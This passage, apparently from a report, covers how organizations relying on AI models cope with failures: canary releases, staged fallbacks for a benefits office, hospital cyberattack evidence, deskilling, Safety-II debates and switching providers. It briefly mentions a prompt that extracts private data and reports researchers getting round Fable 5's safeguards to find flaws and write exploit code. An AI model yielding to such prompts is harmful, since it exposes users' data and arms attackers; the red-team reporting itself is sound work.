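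A fault that affects 0.8% of requests should appear in a canary of about 400 requests. Sonnet 4's users made far more requests than that on the first day, yet the bug lasted more than three weeks before the traffic change made it worse. Anthropic had no measurement that detected the problem, and a misrouted request could still get a reasonable answer.

The bugs were harder to find because they affected only some users, whereas an outage for everyone would have got attention in minutes. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different systems. One corrupted text on servers with Google's chips, and another came from the software that compiles programs for those chips. As a result, users' reports pointed to no single cause.

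A provider can reduce this problem by recording which server, chip and software version produced each answer, then comparing answer quality across them. It could send the same few hundred test questions to every group of servers each hour. It would then see a drop in one group even if the overall average barely moved.

### Urgent security fixes

When attackers already know about a flaw, staging leaves customers exposed while they wait for the fix. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both sent updates everywhere at once for this reason. Doing so has also been easier for engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that staging every settings file takes a lot of work, and that nobody notices the benefit when it succeeds.

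Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 looks at first like a clash between safety and speed. That week, researchers disclosed a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, that let attackers run their own programs on a server without logging in. React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10 (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare had begun blocking attacks on 2 December (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2025). To protect more customers, it started letting its firewall examine larger requests three days later.

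Cloudflare staged an urgent change to handle larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle those requests, so engineers turned it off with a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug in the older traffic software. Engineers had used the off switch in many earlier emergencies, but never on this type of rule. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The staged change did no harm, and the tool didn't need to be turned off so quickly.

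When a fix is urgent, a very short canary may be the best compromise. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, attackers break into two unprotected ones each hour, and one urgent fix in 200 takes every customer offline for an hour. Releasing a fix to everyone at once would then cause an average of 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 customer-hours of outage. A two-hour canary would prevent that but allow about four break-ins, so it makes sense only if a break-in does less harm than 12.5 hours offline, which is unlikely. A three-minute canary would allow only 0.1 break-ins on average. If it catches the same faults, it is worth the delay unless a break-in does more harm than 500 hours offline.

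A three-minute test can realistically catch a crash. In December, alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after a change went out. CrowdStrike's update crashed machines the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine message. But a fix that blocks some legitimate customers without causing a crash could pass a three-minute test, so the company would have to keep measuring after the full release and keep the old version ready.

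If someone publishes a prompt that makes an AI model reveal private data, the provider can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it that rejects such prompts. The filter is the safer emergency fix because if it rejects too much, users will complain within minutes and the provider can switch it off. Retraining may remove the flaw more thoroughly, but it can also change answers to unrelated questions, and a short canary release would probably miss that.

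## Manual fallbacks and graceful degradation

Firebreaks and staged releases limit how many organizations a fault reaches, but the affected organizations still have patients to treat and claims to pay. After the outages of 3 September 2026, an analyst at the research firm Forrester advised companies to prepare fallback workflows, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. One kind is a manual fallback, in which people do the work without the AI system. It can be the last step of graceful degradation, in which a service loses quality or speed in planned steps instead of stopping.

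### Stepping down from full service

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI model to decide claims. If the model fails, the office could step down in this order:

1. A smaller model on the office's own machines decides simple claims and holds the rest. (Switching to another provider's model is an alternative.)
2. Fixed rules approve claims that meet written conditions, such as a renewal with no change in income.
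3. Stored answers repeat earlier decisions, so people who received a payment last month receive the same amount again.
4. Staff decide essential cases only, such as claims from people who can't buy food.
5. The system refuses safely. It records each claim, tells the applicant that the decision will be late, and explains where to get emergency help.

For each step, the office has to decide in advance what triggers it, who can order it, what minimum service it must provide, and when to go back. The thresholds in this table are only examples.

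| Step | Trigger | Authority | Minimum service | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% of requests fail for two minutes | Software | Simple claims | The main model works for 30 minutes |
| Fixed rules | The smaller model fails too | Shift supervisor | Unchanged renewals | A model passes 50 test claims |
| Stored answers | The rules can't get current income data | Shift supervisor | Last month's payments | The data is back and up to date |
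| Staff on essential cases | An urgent claim has waited 30 minutes | Shift supervisor | Every urgent claim the same day | Urgent claims no longer need staff |
| Safe refusal | Staff can't see records or keep up with urgent claims | Head of office or deputy | A dated record of every claim | Staff can take urgent claims again |

Several fallback steps can run at once. For example, rules can renew old claims while staff handle the urgent ones. The people with authority must be reachable at night. Knight Capital's staff had no such plan in 2012.

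The office also needs a plan for going back to normal. It could send a tenth of its claims to the recovered model first, in case the model fails again when every other customer returns. It needs a list of the decisions it made during the outage, because some of the repeated payments will have gone to people whose income had changed.

### The backlog after a six-hour outage

Suppose the AI handles 1,000 cases an hour and staff can handle 150. During an outage, 850 cases an hour go undecided, so a six-hour outage leaves a backlog of 5,100. New cases keep arriving after the AI recovers. If the AI can process cases 10% faster than they arrive, it clears 100 old cases an hour and needs 51 hours to catch up.

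In general, if *a* cases arrive each hour, staff handle *m*, the outage lasts *T* hours and spare capacity afterwards is *s* cases an hour, the time to catch up is

T × (a − m) ÷ s

Each hour of outage therefore creates a backlog that takes 8.5 hours to clear. Doubling the staff's capacity to 300 cases an hour would cut the clearing time from 51 hours to 42, but doubling the spare capacity would cut it to 25.5. If the staff keep deciding cases by hand after the AI recovers, the office clears 250 old cases an hour and finishes in about 20 hours.

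Spare capacity is hardest to get after a correlated failure, because the provider's other customers have backlogs too. If the office can get only 3% extra capacity instead of 10%, it needs 170 hours to clear its backlog.

Putting urgent cases first changes who waits, but not the size of the backlog or the 51 hours. The table assumes that cases arrive evenly and that the office otherwise takes them in order.

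| Order of work | Longest wait, urgent cases | Longest wait, routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Urgent first, if 10% are urgent | None | 5.7 hours |
| Urgent first, if 20% are urgent | 1.5 hours | 6.3 hours |

If 10% of cases are urgent, staff can decide all 100 that arrive each hour without delay and still have time for 50 routine ones. Applicants with urgent cases avoid a wait of up to five hours, and the longest routine wait grows by little more than half an hour. If 20% are urgent, staff fall behind by 50 urgent cases an hour, and routine work stops until the AI is working again.

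Somebody has to find the urgent cases, though. If reading a case to judge its urgency takes a tenth as long as deciding it, sorting 1,000 cases an hour uses two-thirds of the staff's time and leaves enough to decide only 50 cases an hour, half of the urgent ones in the 10% example. A question on the application form, such as "Do you have money for food this week?", would let simple software do the sorting.

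### Hospitals without computers

Cyberattacks on hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how well manual fallbacks work. These attacks usually also cut off access to patient records and test results, so a failure of AI tools alone would probably do less harm today.

On 13 October 2021, attackers locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff labeled blood samples by hand, took results by phone and photographed scans with smartphones. Two midwives checked each newborn's handwritten tag. Staff needed two to three days to produce a full set of forms for admissions, procedures and discharges, which the hospital could have prepared in advance.

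The hospital postponed elective procedures, and ambulances took some patients elsewhere. Over the eight weeks that Abbou and colleagues studied, surgeons performed an average of 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019. Weekly emergency visits fell from 2,480 to 2,084. But heart catheterizations, many of which are urgent, stayed at about 27 a week, as would be expected if the hospital treated urgent cases first. The laboratory system returned in the first week after the attack, the imaging system in the second and full patient records in the fourth.

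Counts of procedures can hide harm to patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) compared US hospitals hit by ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. But deaths in the hospital rose by 34–38% among patients already there when the attack began, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

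Patients who had not yet arrived could go elsewhere. In an earlier draft covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and they found no sign of extra deaths among patients admitted to those nearby hospitals.

Other studies found more strain on neighboring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) recorded longer waits and more people leaving without treatment at two emergency departments near the site of a month-long attack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* reports that Pham and colleagues found survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside the hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at neighboring facilities. A rate of 4.5% could mean one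 survivor among 22 patients, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

Sending patients to a neighboring hospital works only if that hospital is still running. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024.

Paper can work well for a narrower task. After a cyberattack in July 2025, a German psychiatric hospital wrote its prescriptions by hand over two weekends. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, reviewed the records of 250 inpatients and found two minor copying errors in that time. The review covered one hospital for a short period and could find only errors that left a trace in the records.

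### Checking in by hand

On 19 September 2025, a ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace disabled the check-in and boarding software the company supplied to several European airports. At Brussels, one of the worst affected, staff checked in passengers with pen and paper, laptops and iPads, and wrote boarding passes by hand.

Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel half of their departures on Sunday, and again on Monday, but they cancelled far fewer. The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack at Brussels Airport* (2025) lists cancellations for 25 of 234 departures on Saturday, 50 of 257 on Sunday and 40 of 277 on Monday. Travel Tomorrow reported that the share of cancelled flights was down to 6% by Wednesday.

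Handwriting was only part of the fallback. The airport said it was also helped by extra staff, a more spread-out schedule, and the online check-in and self-service bag drop that still worked. Airlines mostly cancelled flights to hubs such as London and Frankfurt, where passengers could take another flight sooner. Delaying the people who have the best alternatives is another way to set priorities.

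Cancellations also understate the disruption. On Sunday, 86% of flights at Brussels were delayed by 15 minutes to four hours, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. The disruption is almost invisible in monthly totals. Berlin Brandenburg Airport's *2.5 million people travelled through BER in September* (2025) reports 17,934 takeoffs and landings, 45 fewer than a year earlier, even though the same attack disrupted Berlin.

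Collins could not guarantee that it would restore Brussels Airport's old system. Rather than wait, the airport brought forward a replacement planned for November, with new servers and 500 workstations, The Brussels Times reported. The airport expected cancellations caused by the attack to end ten days after the attack began. A fallback may have to last until an organization can replace its supplier, so a plan that assumes a six-hour outage may be inadequate.

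### What happens to skills that people stop using

The office's figure of 150 cases an hour holds only if staff still know how to decide them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this becomes less likely as automation improves. Operators who watch a machine do the work get no practice, so they gradually lose their skill. But they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

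The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the work. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled industrial plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. She also warned that the first automated systems relied on people who had once done the job by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills.

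Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last better than others without practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble tracking the plane's position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. A claims officer's work is more like those mental tasks than like flying by hand.

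The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. After late 2021, software that highlights possible growths was on some days and off others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

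The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that overreliance on AI may partly explain it.

There are other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed. The largest falls were at the centers with the highest starting rates, which could partly be a return to average after a lucky period. Even with the software on, doctors found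 adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. Either overreliance or a change in the patients could explain that.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a separate trial, which ran in Norway from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

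| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them performed few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The ratio in the Polish study was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies could be right even if they had measured the same thing.

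In the Polish study, doctors were still using AI on other days, while in the Norwegian study they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish study is the closer match for a short outage, because staff have to work without a tool they used the day before.

### Practice and its cost

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. If an officer can decide five cases an hour, the benefits office needs 30 officers to handle 150 an hour. Giving each officer four hours of practice a month would take 120 hours in total, or about 2.5% of their time.

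The Polish study suggests that AI-free shifts may not be enough. Its doctors performed 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more practice than most offices would allow, and still found fewer adenomas than before. If AI caused the fall, practice alone did not prevent it. Bainbridge thought people learn from practice only when they find out how well they did, so an office could show officers how their decisions compared with the correct ones.

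Drills test the whole procedure, including whether the forms exist and who can order the switch to manual work. But switching off the AI for two hours would leave a backlog of 1,700 cases that would take 17 hours to clear. The office could instead give the fallback team a tenth of its cases, or 100 an hour, which the team can handle without falling behind. The office would still need an occasional larger drill to learn what happens when the team has more cases than it can decide. Eberlein and colleagues recommend routine training in manual work, but they did not compare trained and untrained staff.

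Staff who once did the work by hand cost the most to keep when the office has no other job for them. They can also teach others. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey by Zhao and colleagues of surgical trainees after a ransomware attack on a trauma center. The survey found that trainees accustomed to digital systems struggled with manual methods, so senior surgeons had to teach them. This works only until the senior staff retire, unless they pass on the skill first.

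None of this evidence shows how much practice is enough. Organizations don't need to know that to make the cheapest preparations, such as printed forms, a daily copy of the urgent cases and a list of who can order each step.

### When the system keeps answering

In an availability failure, staff see an error message and know to switch to the fallback. In a correctness failure, they first have to notice that the answers are wrong, and Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to this. She wrote that even motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors found fewer breast cancers on scans when they expected help from AI, so human reviewers may miss mistakes they would have caught working alone.

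The delay also creates a backlog of decisions to recheck. Suppose 5% of the office's decisions are wrong for two days before anyone notices. Of the 48,000 decisions made in that time, 2,400 are wrong, but nobody knows which. Rechecking all 48,000 at 150 an hour would take 320 hours, with no staff left for new cases. If 30% of the decisions were refusals, checking those first would take 96 hours and reach the people who may have gone without money.

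Correlated AI failure calls for a different order of fallbacks than an ordinary outage does. A smaller model from the same company may make the same mistake, and stored answers may include the wrong ones. Fixed rules and staff are safer, as are answers stored before the fault began, if anyone can establish when that was. Normal service should resume only after the model passes test cases that include the kind it got wrong, even if the connection is working.

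Graceful degradation can hide a failure. Bainbridge argued against it in computers because a gradual decline is hard to notice, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously." A system that degrades in planned steps can meet her objection if it announces each step and marks every decision with the step that produced it. For example, an officer who sees that fixed rules approved a claim then knows that no model has read the applicant's letter.

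Staff also need permission to stop the AI when they suspect it is failing. At the benefits office, an unnecessary one-hour stop leaves a backlog of 850 cases, which takes 8.5 hours to clear. A supervisor who expects blame for that backlog will wait for proof while the wrong decisions continue. Switching only the suspect type of claim to staff creates a much smaller backlog, which makes it easier to act early.

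## Resilience engineering and Safety-II

The fallback steps in the previous section only cover failures that someone anticipated. Resilience engineering is the study of how organizations keep working when something happens that they didn't plan for. It grew out of industrial safety in the 2000s, and researchers have since applied it widely in hospitals.

### Two definitions of safety

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two ways of thinking about safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators look for the part that failed, then repair it or put a barrier around it. This assumes that a system can be divided into parts that each either work or don't. People vary more than machines, so under this view they look like the weakest part.

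Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. Staff constantly adjust to shortages, interruptions and conflicting goals, and Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that these adjustments produce both successes and failures. For example, a nurse who skips a second identity check in a crowded waiting room usually gets patients to a doctor sooner. But when two patients have the same name, the shortcut can send one of them for the other's scan. An investigator who studies only the mix-up sees a broken rule and misses the crowding that made the shortcut normal.

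If a process fails once in 10,000 times, a Safety-II analyst also wants to know how the other 9,999 went right. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and accept that familiar methods can deal with most accidents.

### Work as planned and work as done

Hollnagel and his co-authors distinguish work-as-imagined, which procedures describe, from work-as-done, which is what staff actually do. The two differ partly because full compliance is often impossible. A doctor who applied every policy and guideline in full to every patient would have almost no time left for treatment. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force, and a guideline on headache or asthma can run to 50 pages.

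AI can widen this gap because staff adapt to a model's quirks. Suppose a hospital's triage desk uses a model that reads the nurse's notes and suggests, on a scale from 1 to 5, how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The official procedure is for the nurse to enter the notes, read the suggestion, and confirm or override it. But the nurses have discovered that the model underrates chest pain when it comes late in the notes, so they always type it first, though nobody has written this down. If an update makes the model less accurate on notes in that order, the provider's tests may not reveal it, because the testers don't know that nurses write this way.

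### Respond, monitor, learn, anticipate

*How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) divides resilience into four abilities. The last column gives examples of them at the triage desk.

| Ability | What it requires | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Noticing an event, knowing what to do and having the means to do it | A nurse can stop using the model at once, and enough staff can triage without it |
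| Monitor | Early signs that reliably come before trouble | The share of suggestions that nurses override |
| Learn | Behavior that changes after successes as well as failures | Other shifts copy how one shift coped when the model was slow |
| Anticipate | Thinking about changes beyond current operations | Managers ask what they would do if the provider retired the model |

Hollnagel thought all organizations put some effort into responding, but very few put serious effort into anticipating. The right balance depends on the work. For example, a fire brigade needs to respond well more than it needs to forecast.

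He also explained why people learn so little from rare events. People learn when opportunities come often, resemble one another and let them check that they have learned something. Simultaneous failures of several AI providers offer few such opportunities, so organizations have to learn from smaller events, such as an afternoon of slow service or a bad update.

### Stretching beyond the plan

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse once events pass those limits. Graceful extensibility matters when the steps chosen in advance for graceful degradation are no longer enough. After the 2021 cyberattack on Hillel Yaffe hospital, staff showed graceful extensibility by photographing scans with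 their phones.

Woods calls a system saturated when current demands use up everything it can draw on. Suppose the AI is down and three triage nurses can each assess six patients an hour, or 18 in all, while 15 arrive. The nurses can keep up at this rate, but if a bus crash brings 24 extra patients in one hour, 21 people will still be waiting when the hour ends, and the nurses will need another seven hours to catch up. If the shift leader can call on three doctors who work at the same speed, only three people will be waiting when the hour ends.

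Woods describes several ways adaptation breaks down, and each could happen in a hospital that depends on AI. Staff may respond too slowly to keep up with a spreading problem. Departments may work at cross-purposes, for example if the emergency department clears its queue by sending patients to wards that have lost their own AI tools. People may also stick to an outdated approach, such as trusting a model as much as they did before an update changed it.

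Hospitals borrow much of their extra capacity, including agency nurses, beds at neighboring hospitals and the AI provider's support engineers. After a correlated failure, other hospitals will want the same help. A hospital estimating how much extra demand it can handle should therefore count the doctors already in the building separately from borrowed help.

### Three analysts at one desk

Suppose the triage model ranks an 80-year-old woman with a serious blood infection as able to wait. The nurse accepts the suggestion, and the woman collapses three hours later. Nobody had entered her temperature, and the model treated the blank as normal.

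A Safety-I analyst records the model version, the missing temperature and the nurse's decision. The hospital then changes the software so that it does not rank a patient whose temperature hasn't been recorded, and adds the case to its tests for future updates.

A Safety-II analyst spends several ordinary shifts at the desk and records that nurses leave the temperature blank when the only thermometer is in use, and that experienced nurses walk through the waiting room every 20 minutes to check whether anyone seems worse. The hospital buys more thermometers and makes the walk part of somebody's job, so that it still happens on a busy night. The analyst also warns that if the software rejects blanks, hurried nurses may type in a normal temperature to get past the screen.

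A third analyst uses the approach of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who attributes accidents to inadequate control over hazards, or system states that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is that a seriously ill patient waits too long. The analyst records who can prevent that and what information they get. The nurse's screen doesn't show which facts the model lacked, and neither the nurse nor the provider learns what happened to patients who waited. The hospital changes the screen to flag missing facts, schedules a second check for everyone who waits, and sends patients' outcomes to the desk and the provider.

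Records of everyday work are especially useful for detecting a correctness failure that staff are quietly fixing. Suppose the desk sees 200 patients a day and nurses normally override 8% of the model's suggestions, or 16 a day. An update makes the model worse, and the nurses correct its mistakes by overriding 12%, or 24 a day. No patient is harmed, so the failure shows up in the override records but not in a log of harmful incidents.

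The daily number of overrides varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four, so one day with 24 is weak evidence of a change. But a week with 168 overrides is more than five standard deviations above the normal 112. To find errors that the nurses miss, the hospital needs the patient outcomes that Leveson's analyst asked for, because those errors don't lead to overrides.

### Leveson's objections

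Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that Safety-I is a caricature with little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson (2026) gives examples in *Safety-III*. Hospitals sterilize equipment before anyone gets infected, so they don't simply react to accidents. Engineers already keep people in automated systems because people can deal with unexpected events, which is what Hollnagel says Safety-II adds.

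Leveson also objects to the definition of Safety-II. Hollnagel wrote in 2010 that if more things go right, fewer must go wrong, but this is true only if the total stays the same. She points out that a chemical plant can both produce more and pollute more. Similarly, a triage desk that grows from 200 patients a day to 300 could rank more patients correctly and also more incorrectly.

Leveson thinks success teaches people little and can make them overconfident. Operators used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how they worked led to a massive overdose. Staff who skip a step without causing harm conclude that skipping it is safe. A nurse who has accepted 500 good suggestions from an AI model may likewise stop checking them, even though the next one could come from a new version of the model.

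In her alternative, designers first try to eliminate the hazard. If the tubes for drugs, oxygen and food have connectors that don't fit one another, nobody can mix them up, however tired they are. Where that isn't possible, designers have to give people the information they need to notice a hazard in time.

Leveson describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. Similar operations had never required it, but this type was new to the hospital, and nobody had told the nurse about the change. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible for giving the drug, and everyone assumed someone else had done it. Blaming the nurse would not have fixed these problems. The error happened three times before investigators used Leveson's method.

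Resilience engineers reply that no design is complete, so people will always have to fill the gaps. According to the blog post *safe by design* (2020), Leveson thinks relying on people to adapt in this way is dangerous and shows that the designers have not done their job. Both positions are compatible with improving the design first and preparing staff for what it still misses. Hollnagel and colleagues also tell hospitals to stay alert to failure, which partly answers the worry about overconfidence.

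The charge of caricature is stronger for engineering than for hospitals. Leveson herself says that health care uses few formal methods for preventing accidents. In a study of a London health trust's investigations of "never events", serious errors that should never happen, even the best reports scored only slightly over half the available marks. One of their main weaknesses was that they didn't describe how staff actually worked.

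### Does it improve outcomes?

Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) include that study in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, the most useful review of the evidence. They searched eight databases in February 2023, included 22 articles and identified 16 tools for learning from work that goes well. Seventeen of the articles reported empirical research, all from high-income countries. Most relied on staff surveys and interviews, and few measured what happened to patients. The review left out three related methods that other reviews had covered.

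The best results came from two British hospital units. At an acute medical unit, staff regularly studied a case that had gone well and tried to repeat more consistently what had made it succeed. Cardiac arrests fell by more than half. In a children's intensive care unit, staff who prescribed antibiotics well received positive feedback, and antibiotic use fell by 6.5%.

Birkeli and colleagues rated both studies as high quality, but most of the research in the review was descriptive, which makes it hard to rule out other causes. The antibiotics project also rewarded staff for meeting a prescribing standard, which is closer to making work match the plan than to learning from how people depart from it.

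A Swedish neonatal unit had less success. Its staff spent five to ten minutes in the afternoon discussing what had gone well, but most measures of safety culture did not change. They found it hard to learn from problems they had already solved, because they took the solutions for granted. The results may be biased by who answered the survey.

Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Health Care*, reviewed how researchers define and study resilience, not whether it helps patients. The evidence for learning from errors is also thin. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, note that relatively few evaluations of patient safety work show convincing reductions in harm, despite major investment.

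Aviation's excellent safety record is weak evidence for Safety-II. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013) cites 2012 as the safest year on record and argues that growing traffic calls for further improvement. But airlines achieved that safety largely with the methods Safety-II is meant to supplement, and Leveson credits systems engineering for the result. Hollnagel and his co-authors think aviation is so well engineered that its staff need to make few adjustments, so a good result there would be little evidence about hospitals.

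### Measurement and misplaced praise

Hollnagel thinks no single number can measure resilience. He suggests that organizations rate each of the four abilities on a six-point scale from "excellent" to "missing". But a hospital that has never had a serious AI failure has little basis for rating its ability to respond to one.

Counting successes doesn't help much with rare harm. If failures double from one in 10,000 to two, the success rate falls only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Watching people work reveals more, but researchers using one British method spent between 60 and 104 hours on observation alone. Spare capacity is easier to measure, since a manager can check each week how many more patients the desk could handle.

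Praising staff for coping can also become an excuse for leaving a bad design in place. Suppose the triage model makes ten errors a day and nurses catch 95% of them. An error still gets through every two days on average, but the nurses' success makes fixing the model look less urgent, and giving them an award might cost the hospital less than the fix.

Supporters of Safety-II can reply that hospitals find such errors by studying everyday work. But finding them isn't enough, because staff often can't fix the cause. Researchers who questioned blood transfusion staff at three British hospitals found that when the cause of a difficulty was something like understaffing or poor technology, staff often adapted other parts of their work instead. One remedy is to treat every regular workaround as a defect and give a manager a deadline for fixing it.

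### What a technical checklist would miss

The recent work bears on AI only indirectly. Birkeli and colleagues searched for studies three months after ChatGPT's release, too early to find research on hospitals that rely on language models. Leveson discusses automation in general and argues that software, like staff, can respond to a hazard only if it receives information that the hazard exists. Applying these methods to organizations that depend on AI therefore requires extrapolating from older workplaces.

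A hospital can use a technical checklist to confirm that the backup model answers and the rollback works, but it won't learn from the checklist that nurses type chest pain first. Before an update, it could ask staff which of their habits depend on the current model, then test the new version on notes written that way. The transfusion researchers asked staff to describe their biggest or most recent difficulty with a task and what they did about it. The hospital could ask triage nurses the same question once a week, which would take a few minutes.

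The hospital also needs to decide who on each shift can call in extra people and suspend routine work when a problem goes beyond the plan. That person needs to know which departments can spare staff and which are struggling with the same outage.

Woods describes operators of digital infrastructure who try to learn from small failures by reviewing them soon afterwards without assigning blame. Avoiding blame is especially important for AI workarounds. If nurses get into trouble for departing from the manual, they may keep typing chest pain first but stop telling anyone, and the hospital will learn about the workaround only when an update breaks it.

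## Switching providers and open-weight backups

Staff can cover for a missing model for a few hours, sometimes a few days, but an organization that loses its model for weeks needs another one. It can switch to a different provider or keep an open-weight model on its own machines. How long it has to switch, and how long it will need the replacement, depend on why it lost the first model.

### Three ways to lose a provider

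An outage is a technical failure that the provider wants to end as soon as possible. In a deliberate withdrawal, a provider or a government takes a working model out of service. In a commercial cutoff, a provider stops serving one customer but not the others.

| | Outage of 3 September 2026 | Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Planned end of OpenAI models in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | None | 76 days |
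| Time without the model | About three hours for Claude | 19 days | None in the end, but the plan was permanent |
| Who could end it | The provider's engineers | The US government | OpenAI and SpaceX |

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

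The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Customers got the model back the next day.

The suspension probably did little damage, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Another model from the same company was an adequate backup here, but it would have been useless if the order had covered the whole company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. One government's decisions can therefore be a common cause of failures at several providers, even if they share no equipment.

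The commercial case involved Cursor, a coding tool that uses several companies' models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* adds that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and that the 12 November date gave Cursor the longest notice available. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

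The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December, it announced an agreement that kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and added its most advanced ones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

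Losing OpenAI's models might not have done Cursor much harm. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that the models handled about 5% of user traffic, according to Cursor's chief executive, and that users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. A personal account would not have restored everything, though, because some of Cursor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

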